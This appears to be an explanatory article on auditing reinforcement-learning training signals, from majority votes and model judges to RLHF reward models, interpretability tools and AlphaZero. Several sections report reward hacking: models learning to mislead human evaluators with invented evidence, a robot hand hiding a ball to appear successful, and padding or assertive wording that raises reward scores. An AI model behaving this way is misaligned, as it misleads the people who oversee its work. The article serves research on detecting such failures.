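# How far people can audit the training signals that reinforcement learning systems generate for themselves

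## Training signals and what it means to audit them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs, such as chess moves, paragraphs or pieces of code. An algorithm then adjusts the system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, because mathematically it is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions or answers. The training signal is the information the algorithm uses to determine which outputs to make more likely. It is often a numerical reward, but it can also be a label, a preference between two answers or an example to imitate.

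People can supply this signal by writing correct answers or by ranking what the system produces. In a growing number of methods, the system generates the signal instead. A signal counts as self-generated when its tasks, answers or scores come from the system in training or from a copy of it. The early successes were in games. According to *SPADE* (2026), AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with no human data through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. Language models now learn from votes among their own answers, from grades they give their own work and from exercises they write.

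Auditing a training signal means checking whether it rewards what its designers intended. People can do this themselves or with tools they direct, and how much they can check depends heavily on the kind of signal.

### How a score becomes a change in behaviour

Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe how reinforcement learning is usually set up for language models. Each task pairs a prompt with a grader, such as a unit test or another language model applying a rubric. The model being trained attempts the task, the grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm updates the model's weights to reinforce what worked.

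Many experiments on self-generated signals use an update called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a whole group of attempts, 64 of them in the original experiments. Every attempt receives a reward, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

When an attempt scores above its group's average, its advantage is positive, and the update raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in the attempt. A negative advantage lowers those probabilities. Older methods judged whether a score was better than expected by training a separate value network to predict the final result from the current state. This method uses the group average instead.

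Suppose the policy is asked for the full price of a train ticket that costs €40 after a 20 per cent discount. The answer is 50, because 80 per cent of 50 is 40, but it is easy to add a fifth of 40 and answer 48. The policy makes eight attempts, of which three end in 50 and five in 48. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the group's mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77.

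An auditor can draw some conclusions from the arithmetic alone. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *OR Else* (2026) notes that, in practice, a small constant is added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the advantages. A grader that is too generous therefore does little harm if it is equally generous to all attempts at a question, but a grader that favours one kind of wrong answer over the others does damage.

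The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger on questions where nearly all attempts are right or nearly all are wrong. When four of eight attempts earn the reward, each of those four has an advantage of +1.00. When only one does, its advantage is +2.65. A single mistaken reward in a group of otherwise rejected answers therefore has a large effect on the weights. The formula does not take into account where a reward came from, so a false reward changes the weights exactly as a true one would.

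### One question, five signals

Developers could have people compare the ticket answers. An annotator reads two attempts, one ending in 50 and one in 48, and marks the better one. Annotators rely on their own judgement, guided by the employer's instructions, and do not always agree. A comparison ranks the two attempts but gives neither a numerical score, so developers either train on the preferences directly or train a reward model, a network that predicts how good an output would seem to a judge.

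Someone writes a fixed answer key before training begins and so sets the standard for a correct answer. A program then extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the reference answer, 50. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compares this rule with the rule for a vote. The two differ in one symbol, because the vote replaces the reference answer with the most frequent answer in the group.

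That substitution is the whole method of *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose reward function fits in a few lines of code. It uses an agreement reward, which an attempt earns by giving the same answer as the system's other attempts. On the ticket question, 48 wins by five votes to three and is treated as correct, so the advantages change sign: +0.77 for each attempt that ends in 48 and −1.29 for each that ends in 50. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded version in which the reward for an answer is the share of the group that agrees with it, here 5/8 for 48 and 3/8 for 50. With only two answers, the standardised advantages are the same. The majority happens to be wrong in this example, but Wilson and colleagues report that voting frequently recovers most of the improvement that true answers would bring.

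The model can also grade itself. A copy of it, called a model judge, receives the question and one attempt, with no reference answer, and accepts or rejects the attempt. Its standard is whatever it finds convincing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such a judge scores plausibility, so a tidy derivation of 48 may well pass. Developers can give the judge written criteria. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a model score proofs by a rubric: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

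A game fits the ticket question badly because the question has no opponent. Researchers instead train models on games and hope that the skill carries over. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained one language model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a miniature form of poker and a simple negotiation, then tested it on mathematics. The rules of each game assigned 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. These rules give a firm standard for judging who won, but no standard for judging an answer about the price of the ticket.

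### Four objects and three degrees of audit

An auditor can examine the scoring rule, the tasks and data, the individual scores, or the learned objective. A fault in one may not show up in the others.

The scoring rule is the code, rubric, set of instructions or game rules that turns an output into a score. Sometimes an auditor can find the fault just by reading it. In an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the model has to translate six digits into a string of twelve, and the automatic checker checks only the last two. A string that is wrong except for its ending earns the same reward as a fully correct one. Training on such a rule encourages reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure.

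Tasks and data matter because even a faultless rule can be applied to bad questions. Where the system writes its own tasks, a filter called a data gate decides which of them enter the training pool. Pu and colleagues treat the gate and the reward as separate controls with separate effects. People outside the developer's company may have access only to the finished model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares the released model's token probabilities with those of the model it started from to try to infer whether a given prompt was used in training. This method requires no training logs, but it does require the original model or something close to it.

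Even when the scoring rule is sensible, an individual score can be wrong because of a misprint in the answer key or an annotator's mistake. A correct score can also be uninformative. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, recommends that developers log every attempt in full, along with each component of its reward. In its example, a score of 0.42 does not show why the failures happened, but the log shows that the model made ungrounded guesses about obscure entities. It also warns that the score rises when a model games it, which makes the score a poor way to detect gaming.

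The learned objective is what the trained system actually pursues, and it may differ from the reward. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, distinguish the value that the human designer places on outcomes from the reward, which is only a tool for steering behaviour. They call a behaviour "incentivized" when the training signal locally raises its probability, which does not imply that the model reasons about rewards. This narrow definition is useful because training demonstrably changes the probabilities of the outputs it scored, but that change does not establish what general aim, if any, lies behind the new behaviour. A signal can therefore be fully checkable even when the objective that a system learns from it is not. For example, an answer key that accepts 50 gives the same reward to a system that understands percentages and to one that has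 memorised the answer to this question.

Audits also differ in depth. Inspecting a signal requires that a person can read it. Measuring it requires expressing its error as a number. Checking it requires testing it against an independent measure of correctness that the system cannot see and does not train on, such as a held-out answer key.

It is easy to overrate measurements of a training signal that are not checked against outside evidence. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a vote into two parts. The first is chance variation in a finite sample. Eight fresh attempts at the ticket question might favour 50, for example, and repeating the vote would expose this kind of error. The second is bias in the policy itself. If the policy answers 48 six times in ten, a thousand attempts will only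 make a majority for 48 more certain. According to the paper, such a bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. Model judges raise the same difficulty. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) collected 32 verdicts from a judge on each pair of answers. On questions of helpfulness, an average of 91.9 per cent of the verdicts matched the majority for their pair, but the paper cautions that this consistency does not make the judge a good stand-in for human preferences.

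Where an independent check exists, the result can be summarised by the reward–truth gap, which is the score from the training signal minus the accuracy measured by the check. In the ticket example, the vote gives an average reward of 0.625 while 0.375 of the attempts are correct, so the gap is 0.25. Zhou computes the gap for a model judge, using an answer key hidden from both the judge and the training process. Pu and colleagues compute it for agreement rewards, using the output of executed code as the truth. In one of Zhou's settings, which suppressed step-by-step reasoning and so kept accuracy low, the judge eventually passed 94 per cent of answers when 20 per cent were correct.

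Zhou also breaks the gap into its causes:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, so a policy that is right 90 per cent of the time leaves room for a gap of at most 0.1. A gap of zero is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because the two kinds of error can cancel out. If 50 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 40 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, the pass rate equals the accuracy even though the judge has misjudged 20 answers. A judge that accepts everything produces the largest possible gap, but no learning under the group-relative update. Any audit should therefore report the false-positive rate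 alongside the gap.

The table gives the highest degree of audit possible in principle for someone with full access to a training run. No signal lets a person simply read off the learned objective, so the table lists another aim that could earn the same score. The last row covers tasks that the system writes for itself, whose answers come from running code.

| Signal | Scoring rule | Tasks and data | Individual scores | Learned objective: a rival aim |
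|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | Inspect the instructions; the annotator's reasons stay largely private | Inspect | Measure with a second annotator; check where a right answer exists | Pleasing the annotator |
| Fixed answer key | Inspect | Inspect | Check by solving the question again | Reaching the answer by faulty reasoning |
| Vote among attempts | Inspect | Inspect | Measure sampling noise; check only with an outside key | Agreeing with itself |
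| Model's own grade | Inspect the prompt or rubric, but not the judgement | Inspect | Measure consistency; check only with an outside key or expert | Looking right to the judge |
| Game result | Inspect | Inspect samples, since play generates the positions | Check by replaying the game | Beating one familiar opponent |
| Self-written task, answer from running code | Inspect | Inspect samples and the gate | Check by running the code again | Mastering a narrow kind of task |

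### Why developers use signals they find harder to check

The plainest reason is price, which Banerjee and colleagues put at about $1.30 for a human preference example and one to two cents for a synthetic one. The human figure covers only labour and comes from an earlier effort that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for some 39,000 to 45,000 examples. The synthetic figure comes from commercial rates for running the models. In their experiments, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where they trained on both. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and it never caught up on summarisation. However, a language model judged these comparisons, and the researchers validated it against two people on just 50 comparisons per task.

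Human-made tasks are scarce as well as expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 for one task with its grader, and one founder said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. A question that the model always fails or always solves yields no advantage, and one interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. A stronger policy needs a steady supply of harder questions, which a system could provide by writing its own or by playing against an opponent that improves along with it.

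Some work is hard for people to grade. An answer key cannot score a proof, which may have no final number to compare. Shao and colleagues observe that even where there is one, a model can reach it through flawed logic or lucky errors. At first, they had mathematicians score proofs by hand. This took longer as the problems grew harder and the mistakes subtler, so they had models write many critiques of each proof and used other model runs to confirm or reject the alleged faults. This pipeline entirely replaced human annotation in the last two rounds of training. They report that quality checks found good agreement between the pipeline's labels and expert judgement, so people had moved from supplying the training signal to auditing it.

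## Human annotation and the reward models trained on it

Many training signals still begin with a person who follows a written guideline to choose between two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from those choices and then scores what the policy writes. Human judgements reach the policy only through the reward model's generalisation from them, so an audit has to cover both the people and the reward model.

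### From guideline to reward

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model built to follow users' instructions, is the classic example of training on human annotation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and that the researchers then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them, so an annotator who misjudges one answer can get up to eight comparisons wrong.

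Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An auditor who had only the evaluation instructions would misunderstand what the training rewarded.

Most reward models learn from such pairs through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The network gives each answer a score r, and the formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

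P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose the reward model gives 2.3 to attempt A at the ticket question, whose final answer is 50, and 1.3 to attempt B, whose final answer is 48. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73 per cent. The chance would be 50 per cent if the difference were 0 and 95 per cent if it were 3.

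Training raises the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotators' choices by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The size of this loss's gradient determines how strongly each label changes the scores. When A scores 1 higher than B, the gradient has magnitude 0.27 for a label favouring A, which widens the difference, and 0.73 for a label favouring B, which narrows it. At that difference, one mistaken label for B outweighs two correct labels for A.

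The score difference between A and B settles at about 1 when 73 annotators in 100 choose A. It therefore measures how consistently annotators choose A, not how much better A is. Training keeps widening the difference if everyone slightly prefers A, but the difference settles near 1 if a quarter of the annotators object strongly to A.

Adding 10 to the score of every answer leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score means nothing on its own. The group-relative update can also remove the size of a difference between scores, because it divides by the spread of scores within a group. Suppose a reward model gives every answer of 48 a score 0.01 higher than every answer of 50, which corresponds to a preference of 50.25 per cent. On the eight ticket attempts, the advantages are +0.77 and −1.29, exactly as they were for the majority vote. The update therefore changes the policy as much as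 it would for a clear preference, even though the annotators were almost indifferent.

### What an auditor can check in the labels

An auditor can read the guideline, have someone relabel a sample, ask annotators for their reasons and measure how often annotators agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Annotators who had produced none of that data agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. If every annotator independently picked the better answer with the same probability, agreement of 72.6 per cent would mean that probability was about 84 per cent.

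However, annotators tend to make the same mistakes because the same things mislead them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judge whether programs were correct. The students' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63, but at only 0.49 with actual correctness, as measured by a full set of unit tests. A crude rule that accepted any program passing the two easiest tests correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59. In a pilot study, the evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program, so the agreement partly reflected a shared shortcut.

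An auditor learns more from relabelling when the second annotator has more time or better tools than the first. The answer key for QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, comes from three to five people who answered without a time limit. A second annotator working under the same conditions as the first can catch careless mistakes but will probably repeat any error those conditions cause.

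An annotator's explanation for choosing an answer, even a fluent one, does not prove that they chose it for that reason. Psychologists have found that when an experimenter swaps people's choice for the option they rejected, they often fail to notice and then explain why they preferred it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) examines this effect, called choice blindness, in human and AI feedback.

Outsiders can audit preference data that a company publishes. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni et al., 2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a widely used collection of human comparisons. The audit examined the dataset's content by hand and with automated tools, and tested how it affected the safety of models. It concluded that quality problems and a poorly conceived notion of harm can make a model behave more safely towards some demographic groups than others. Relabelling the data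 would be unlikely to reveal the problem with the notion of harm, because a second annotator would apply the same notion.

### Being convincing and being right

When an annotator checks only some aspects of an output, training rewards the policy for getting those aspects right, even if the rest are wrong. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at persuading people without making it more accurate. They distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and how it scores on an automatic reward that imitates such judgments. Training directly raises the automatic reward, and they measured how the other two changed.

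In the question-answering task, a model read a QuALITY story of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on human judgements of this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, they used the crude two-test rule as the reward.

They then recruited 35 evaluators through the freelance platform Upwork. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. These evaluators had three minutes for each answer, while the ten students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. For 250 sampled questions per task, both groups judged outputs from before and after training. They did not know which model had produced each output, and they earned more for correct decisions.

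| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing on its two-option questions. The trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

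A later audit of the training code changed what we can conclude from these figures. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the reward model in the question-answering task never received the story. It received only a question, two possible answers and an argument, so it could reward the argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story. The policy received only the beginning of the story. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of these shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question.

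Under those conditions, the policy had almost no way to learn to answer correctly. It learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. Chandna and colleagues fixed the setting that used the general reward model by supplying the full stories, switching to a newer base model and letting it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original setup it had drifted from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

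The original study's first author defended the design, arguing that human judges in earlier research also lacked the full story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information, and that the published paper mentions neither the shortened stories nor the reward model's missing text.

The reanalysis has weaknesses too. In one further run, Chandna and colleagues put the missing-text faults back but kept the newer model and the step-by-step prompting. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn the task, but it cannot fully explain the reward hacking, which they attribute entirely to it. They also reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They did not retrain the model on the programming task, where roughly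 a third of the prompts were cut short.

The human measurements are still a valid record of how people judged these outputs, and they show that approval can rise while accuracy does not improve. They are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a competent developer would give the reward model the text it needs. Chandna and colleagues found the fault by tracing what text the code passed to each model. Neither annotator agreement nor relabelling would have exposed it.

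*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar pattern in other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the evaluator's top rating, 48 per cent more than before. Four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent on the paper's Marketplace benchmark: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strong that incentive is when paid annotators, rather than users, supply the feedback.

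### Annotators who see only part of what happened

In an early experiment by Amodei and colleagues (2017), people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the camera and the ball, and viewers rewarded it because they thought it had succeeded. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) model such mistakes mathematically and examine when researchers can still recover what the person values.

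They describe each behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Its true value is a weighted sum over the features, and the person's feedback uses the same weights but applies them to what the person believes happened:

value = Σ (actual strength of feature × worth of feature)

feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature × worth of feature)

Suppose the features are "ball grasped", worth 1 to the viewer, and "ball hidden from view". The hand hides the ball without grasping it, so the actual strengths are 0 for grasped and 1 for hidden. The viewer believes the reverse and gives feedback of 1. An algorithm that credits this feedback to what actually happened will learn to hide the ball. If researchers know what the viewer believed, they can credit the 1 to grasping instead.

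Even then, the feedback does not reveal how much the viewer would like or dislike a hidden ball. The viewer never believes a ball is hidden, so that value is always multiplied by a believed strength of zero, and any number fits the data. Lang and Forré call a model of the person's beliefs complete when no such ambiguity remains about the value of any behaviour that can occur. In this example, a second camera angle from which the viewer recognises the trick would supply the missing information, but more annotators at the first camera would not, even if they all agreed.

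The same mathematics covers people who see everything but cannot interpret it, such as someone judging whether a difficult proof is correct. It is hard to apply in practice because researchers rarely know what an evaluator believed. Lang and Forré show that, under certain conditions, a broader model of the evaluator's beliefs can replace the exact one, and they suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model. Their work is theoretical, and they did not test this suggestion.

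### The network that does most of the scoring

Annotators compare far fewer answers than a training run produces. In a run that makes 64 attempts at each of 10,000 questions, the reward model supplies all 640,000 scores. When the reward model generalises badly from the annotators' choices, people don't see most of its mistakes.

These mistakes can be large. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles. In the easy part of the benchmark, where the correct answer tends to be better formatted, the models picked the correct answer 88 per cent of the time on average. In the hard part, where the incorrect answer is better formatted, they did so 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

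A standard reward model outputs a single number without explanation. Several tools use sparse autoencoders to try to explain how the model produced it. The hidden state at a given layer of a language model is a list of thousands of numbers, each of which helps represent many things at once. A sparse autoencoder learns to convert this list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and to reconstruct the original from it. Researchers hope that each entry in the longer list, called a feature, corresponds to one thing that a person can name.

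### Scores built from features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses such features to build a reward model called SARM. SARM passes a prompt and an answer through the lower half of a language model, and a sparse autoencoder converts the hidden state at the final token into features. The score is the sum of the features' activations, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any one answer, so an auditor can list every contribution to a score exactly.

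The feature descriptions are less reliable than the sums. GPT-4o wrote each description after reading passages that activated the feature. It described one feature as relating to communication, privacy and ethics, but one of the three examples shown is a stock closing line inviting further questions. Another feature, described as relating to derogatory, offensive or illegal content, is active on a mild joke about sausages.

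At the largest size, SARM's readability did not reduce its accuracy. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, while GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. When the researchers changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe answers, scores for good answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly changed. Changing a weight must change the score wherever the feature is active, so the useful finding is that this feature was active mainly where the researchers expected. The main experiments do not test whether someone who had read the descriptions could predict the score of a new answer.

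*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses features to build a reward model that takes few resources to train. The method uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers and the hidden states of an existing language model, which stays unchanged, to find the 128 features that are active more often on preferred answers and the 128 that are active more often on rejected ones. It then measures how closely a new answer's hidden state aligns with the direction of each of these 256 features, and a small network turns the measurements into a score.

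Liu and colleagues trained SparseRM with around 1,000 labelled examples and tested it on truthfulness, general safety and adversarial prompts. On the larger of two Gemma models, it was the most accurate of the reward models they compared on truthfulness and beat most of them on the other two tasks, while training less than 1 per cent as many parameters. These results show that its scores match the labels, but they do not test any explanation of the scores. SparseRM is also harder to interpret than SARM. Each answer gets a number for every direction, and the small network mixes these numbers, so the score is not a simple sum of separate contributions.

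### Switching off a bias

SteerRM corrects the scores of an existing reward model without further training. It uses a sparse autoencoder made for the same base language model and pairs of answers that have the same words but different formatting. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 such pairs and checked 50 of them by hand. They then selected the ten features whose activity rose most strongly and consistently with formatting. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets these features to zero, rebuilds the hidden state and lets the calculation continue.

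Average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy part, where good formatting had been a helpful clue, and by 1.0 point where both answers had the same formatting. The correction narrowed the gap between the easy and hard parts from 42 points to 29, so about 70 per cent of the gap remained. These results do not support the paper's claim that the method eliminates differences based on format, though some of the remaining gap may come from other aspects of style.

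Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states did much worse, lowering the six models' overall accuracies to between 48 and 60 per cent. The features also carried over imperfectly from one reward model to another. Switching off one model's features in another model, Tulu, raised accuracy on the hard part from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent but lowered accuracy on the easy part from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent.

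One feature shows why an auditor should look at examples as well as descriptions. GPT-4o mini described it as marking sections that highlight key attributes of things, but in the examples it is active on the pairs of asterisks that produce bold type. Someone who read only the description might have taken the feature for a reasonable preference for informative content.

SteerRM predicts that, on new text, switching off the selected features will help when formatting favours the wrong answer. The results match this prediction, and a smaller test with added politeness gave a similar result. However, the prediction concerns one known bias. The researchers had to suspect it before they could construct the pairs, so the method cannot look for biases that nobody has thought of.

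### Explanations tested by editing the answer

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain another model's scores without a predefined list of possible causes. Given a prompt, two answers and which answer scored higher, the explainer writes short descriptions of behaviours that might account for the difference, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".

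To test an explanation, another model edits both answers. It adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. An explanation counts as a full success only if both scores change as predicted. The researchers trained the explainer on these results so that it learned to favour explanations that passed the tests over ones that only sounded plausible.

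In one of their examples, the task is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the correct answer is v = −1. The reward model gave 2.4 to a response that just said 4, and 4.8 to one that worked through the steps, made a mistake and arrived at 24. The second response's score fell by 3.6 when the editing model removed the step-by-step explanation, and the first response's score rose by 1.3 when the editing model added one. The reward model gave points for the appearance of working through the problem, even though both answers were wrong.

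He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs of answers for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. Between 38 and 48 per cent of the explanations passed both edits. About a quarter would pass if the edits moved scores up or down at random, so the explanations contain real information, but more than half failed. Of the explanations from untrained GPT-4o, 35 to 38 per cent passed.

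The paper also reports "preference prediction accuracy" of 82 to 92 per cent. A language model received an explanation and both answers, without the scores, and had to pick the answer that fitted the explanation better. But the explainer knew which answer had won, so it could do well by describing anything distinctive about the winner, whether or not that feature had affected the score.

A stricter test would give someone a general description of a reward model's tendencies and ask them to predict its choices between unseen answers, without telling anyone the scores beforehand. A simple rule such as "the longer answer wins" would provide a baseline. He and colleagues condensed the explanations for one reward model into 15 general tendencies, such as favouring direct answers, visible structure and a friendly tone. These could be used in such a test, but the published evaluation does not use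 them to make blind predictions.

The explanations do have a practical use. From 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six ways to raise one reward model's score without improving the answer, including padding, more assertive wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They wrote these tricks into rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep scoring those answers below the better ones. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the extra data. On a test of general judgement, the model trained against the tricks did slightly worse than the original.

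All these tools apply equally to reward models trained on AI labels, because they use the network and its scores, regardless of who made the original comparisons. One of the reward models that He and colleagues examined, Skywork-Reward-V2, learned from preference data that people and AI systems had curated together. People still have to decide which of a reward model's tendencies are faults. He and colleagues counted a tendency as a possible bias only if it appeared where the reward model had disagreed with a human preference. With labels from a model judge, the same comparison would show only that two models disagreed, and a person would still have to read the answers to learn which was right.

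## Game results and what a self-taught player learns from them

The rules of chess determine who won a finished game, so no one has to judge the quality of play. AlphaZero trained only on games against itself, so its training signal came entirely from the rules, its own search and its own network. People can check some of these sources much more fully than others.

### One position through AlphaZero's training

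AlphaZero's network receives a position and returns p, a probability for each legal move, and v, a single number that predicts the result for the player to move. The value of v ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to look ahead. It follows a line of play until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, has the network evaluate that position, and updates its estimate of every move along the line. The search visits a move more often if the network gave it a high probability or if it leads to positions with good evaluations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a training run in which the search ran 800 of these simulations before each move.

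Suppose White has three possible moves: a quiet rook move, a knight sacrifice and a pawn push. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and estimates the position's value v at 0.2. The search then visits the rook move 160 times, the sacrifice 560 times and the pawn push 80 times. Dividing these counts by their total, 800, gives search probabilities π of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. White plays the sacrifice and goes on to win, so the final result z is 1 for White. It would be 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

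Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result with the actual one and comes to (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds the products and reverses the sign. Here it comes to 1.14, and it would fall to 0.80 if p matched π. The third term discourages large weights, and the constant c sets how strongly. An update on this position raises v and moves probability from the rook move to the sacrifice, although no person labelled the sacrifice as good.

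The training run that McGrath and colleagues studied lasted a million updates. Training drew batches of 4,096 from the latest million positions, and a newer version of the network took over the self-play games after every 1,000 updates.

Every position in White's game gets the same result, including any where White blundered and Black failed to notice. These accidents partly average out over many games. If ten games from very similar positions end in seven wins, one draw and two losses, the first term is smallest when v is 0.5. This is the average result from those positions when AlphaZero plays both sides, and it may be different against another opponent.

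### What a person can recompute

The result z is the easiest part to check, because an auditor with a list of the moves can replay the game under the rules and see how it ended.

Many of AlphaZero's training games stopped early. In the run that McGrath and colleagues describe, it played only 20 per cent of its games to the end regardless of the evaluation. In the other 80 per cent, a side resigned once the network gave it an expected score of 5 per cent or less. The result of a resigned game depends on the network's own evaluation, so an auditor cannot confirm it from the moves and the rules alone. The auditor can, however, test the resignation rule on the 20 per cent of games played without it, by counting how often a side that would have resigned went on to win or draw.

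An auditor can check π by rerunning the search with the saved network and the same settings. AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities during self-play, so an exact match also requires the original random numbers. A match confirms that the search produced the recorded visits, but not that the sacrifice was the best move, because the second search relies on the same p and v as the first. If v badly underrates the positions after the sacrifice, both searches will visit it too rarely. A much longer search or a different chess program would be a better check of the move.

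Anyone with the weights can also compute v and measure its average error by comparing it with the results of many games. But an auditor can't tell by looking at the network's internal numbers whether a v of 0.2 reflects an exposed king, an extra pawn or something that chess players have no word for. Each of the network's 20 layers produces 16,384 of these numbers, and none of them has a label.

### Looking for human concepts

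McGrath and colleagues tried to find out what AlphaZero's network represents by training probes. A probe is a small model that tries to predict a concept from the network's internal activity:

predicted concept = w · activity + b

The list w contains one weight for each of the 16,384 numbers in a layer, and training pushes most of these weights to zero. The researchers took many of their concepts, including material, mobility and king safety, from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose evaluation formula people wrote by hand. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a position contains a fork or a pin. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many points in the network's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and then tested the probes on other positions.

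They also trained some probes on the raw description of the board, and others to predict random numbers instead of concepts. If a probe does better on a layer's activity than on the raw board, the network's calculations have made the concept easier to extract. The random numbers show whether such a probe can fit any values, even meaningless ones.

The probes recovered many human concepts more accurately from the network's layers than from the raw board. Many of these concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. The researchers then tried to predict v from the human concepts. In these predictions, material mattered most early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later.

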